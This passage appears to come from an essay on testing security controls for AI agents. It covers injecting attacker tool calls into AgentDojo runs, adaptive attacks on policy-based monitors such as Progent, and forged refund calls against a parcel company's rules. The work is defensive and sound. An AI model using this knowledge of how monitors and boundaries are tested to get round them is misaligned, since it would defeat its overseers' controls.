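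That average wouldn't satisfy Rittenhouse and Johnson, whose argument requires a control that works after the model has failed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) shows how to test one. Its version of AgentDojo inserts the attacker's tool call into the agent's run, after the first legitimate call, to simulate a model that the attacker fully controls. The model has no chance to refuse the inserted call, so a blocked call is evidence that the rule works. The test still needs a separate measure of utility.

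Anthropic reports how often attacks on the model succeed after many adaptive attempts, and it also examines incidents in which a boundary worked as designed but data still got out. A low attack success rate alone would not persuade the company to remove the boundary.

Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. It used a single attack template against Progent on AgentDojo, and the defence held. The parcel company can test its refund rules directly, without a model or a persuasive email. An employee can submit forged calls to a copy of the refund system, with wrong accounts, excessive amounts and other customers' parcels, and check whether any call results in a refund.
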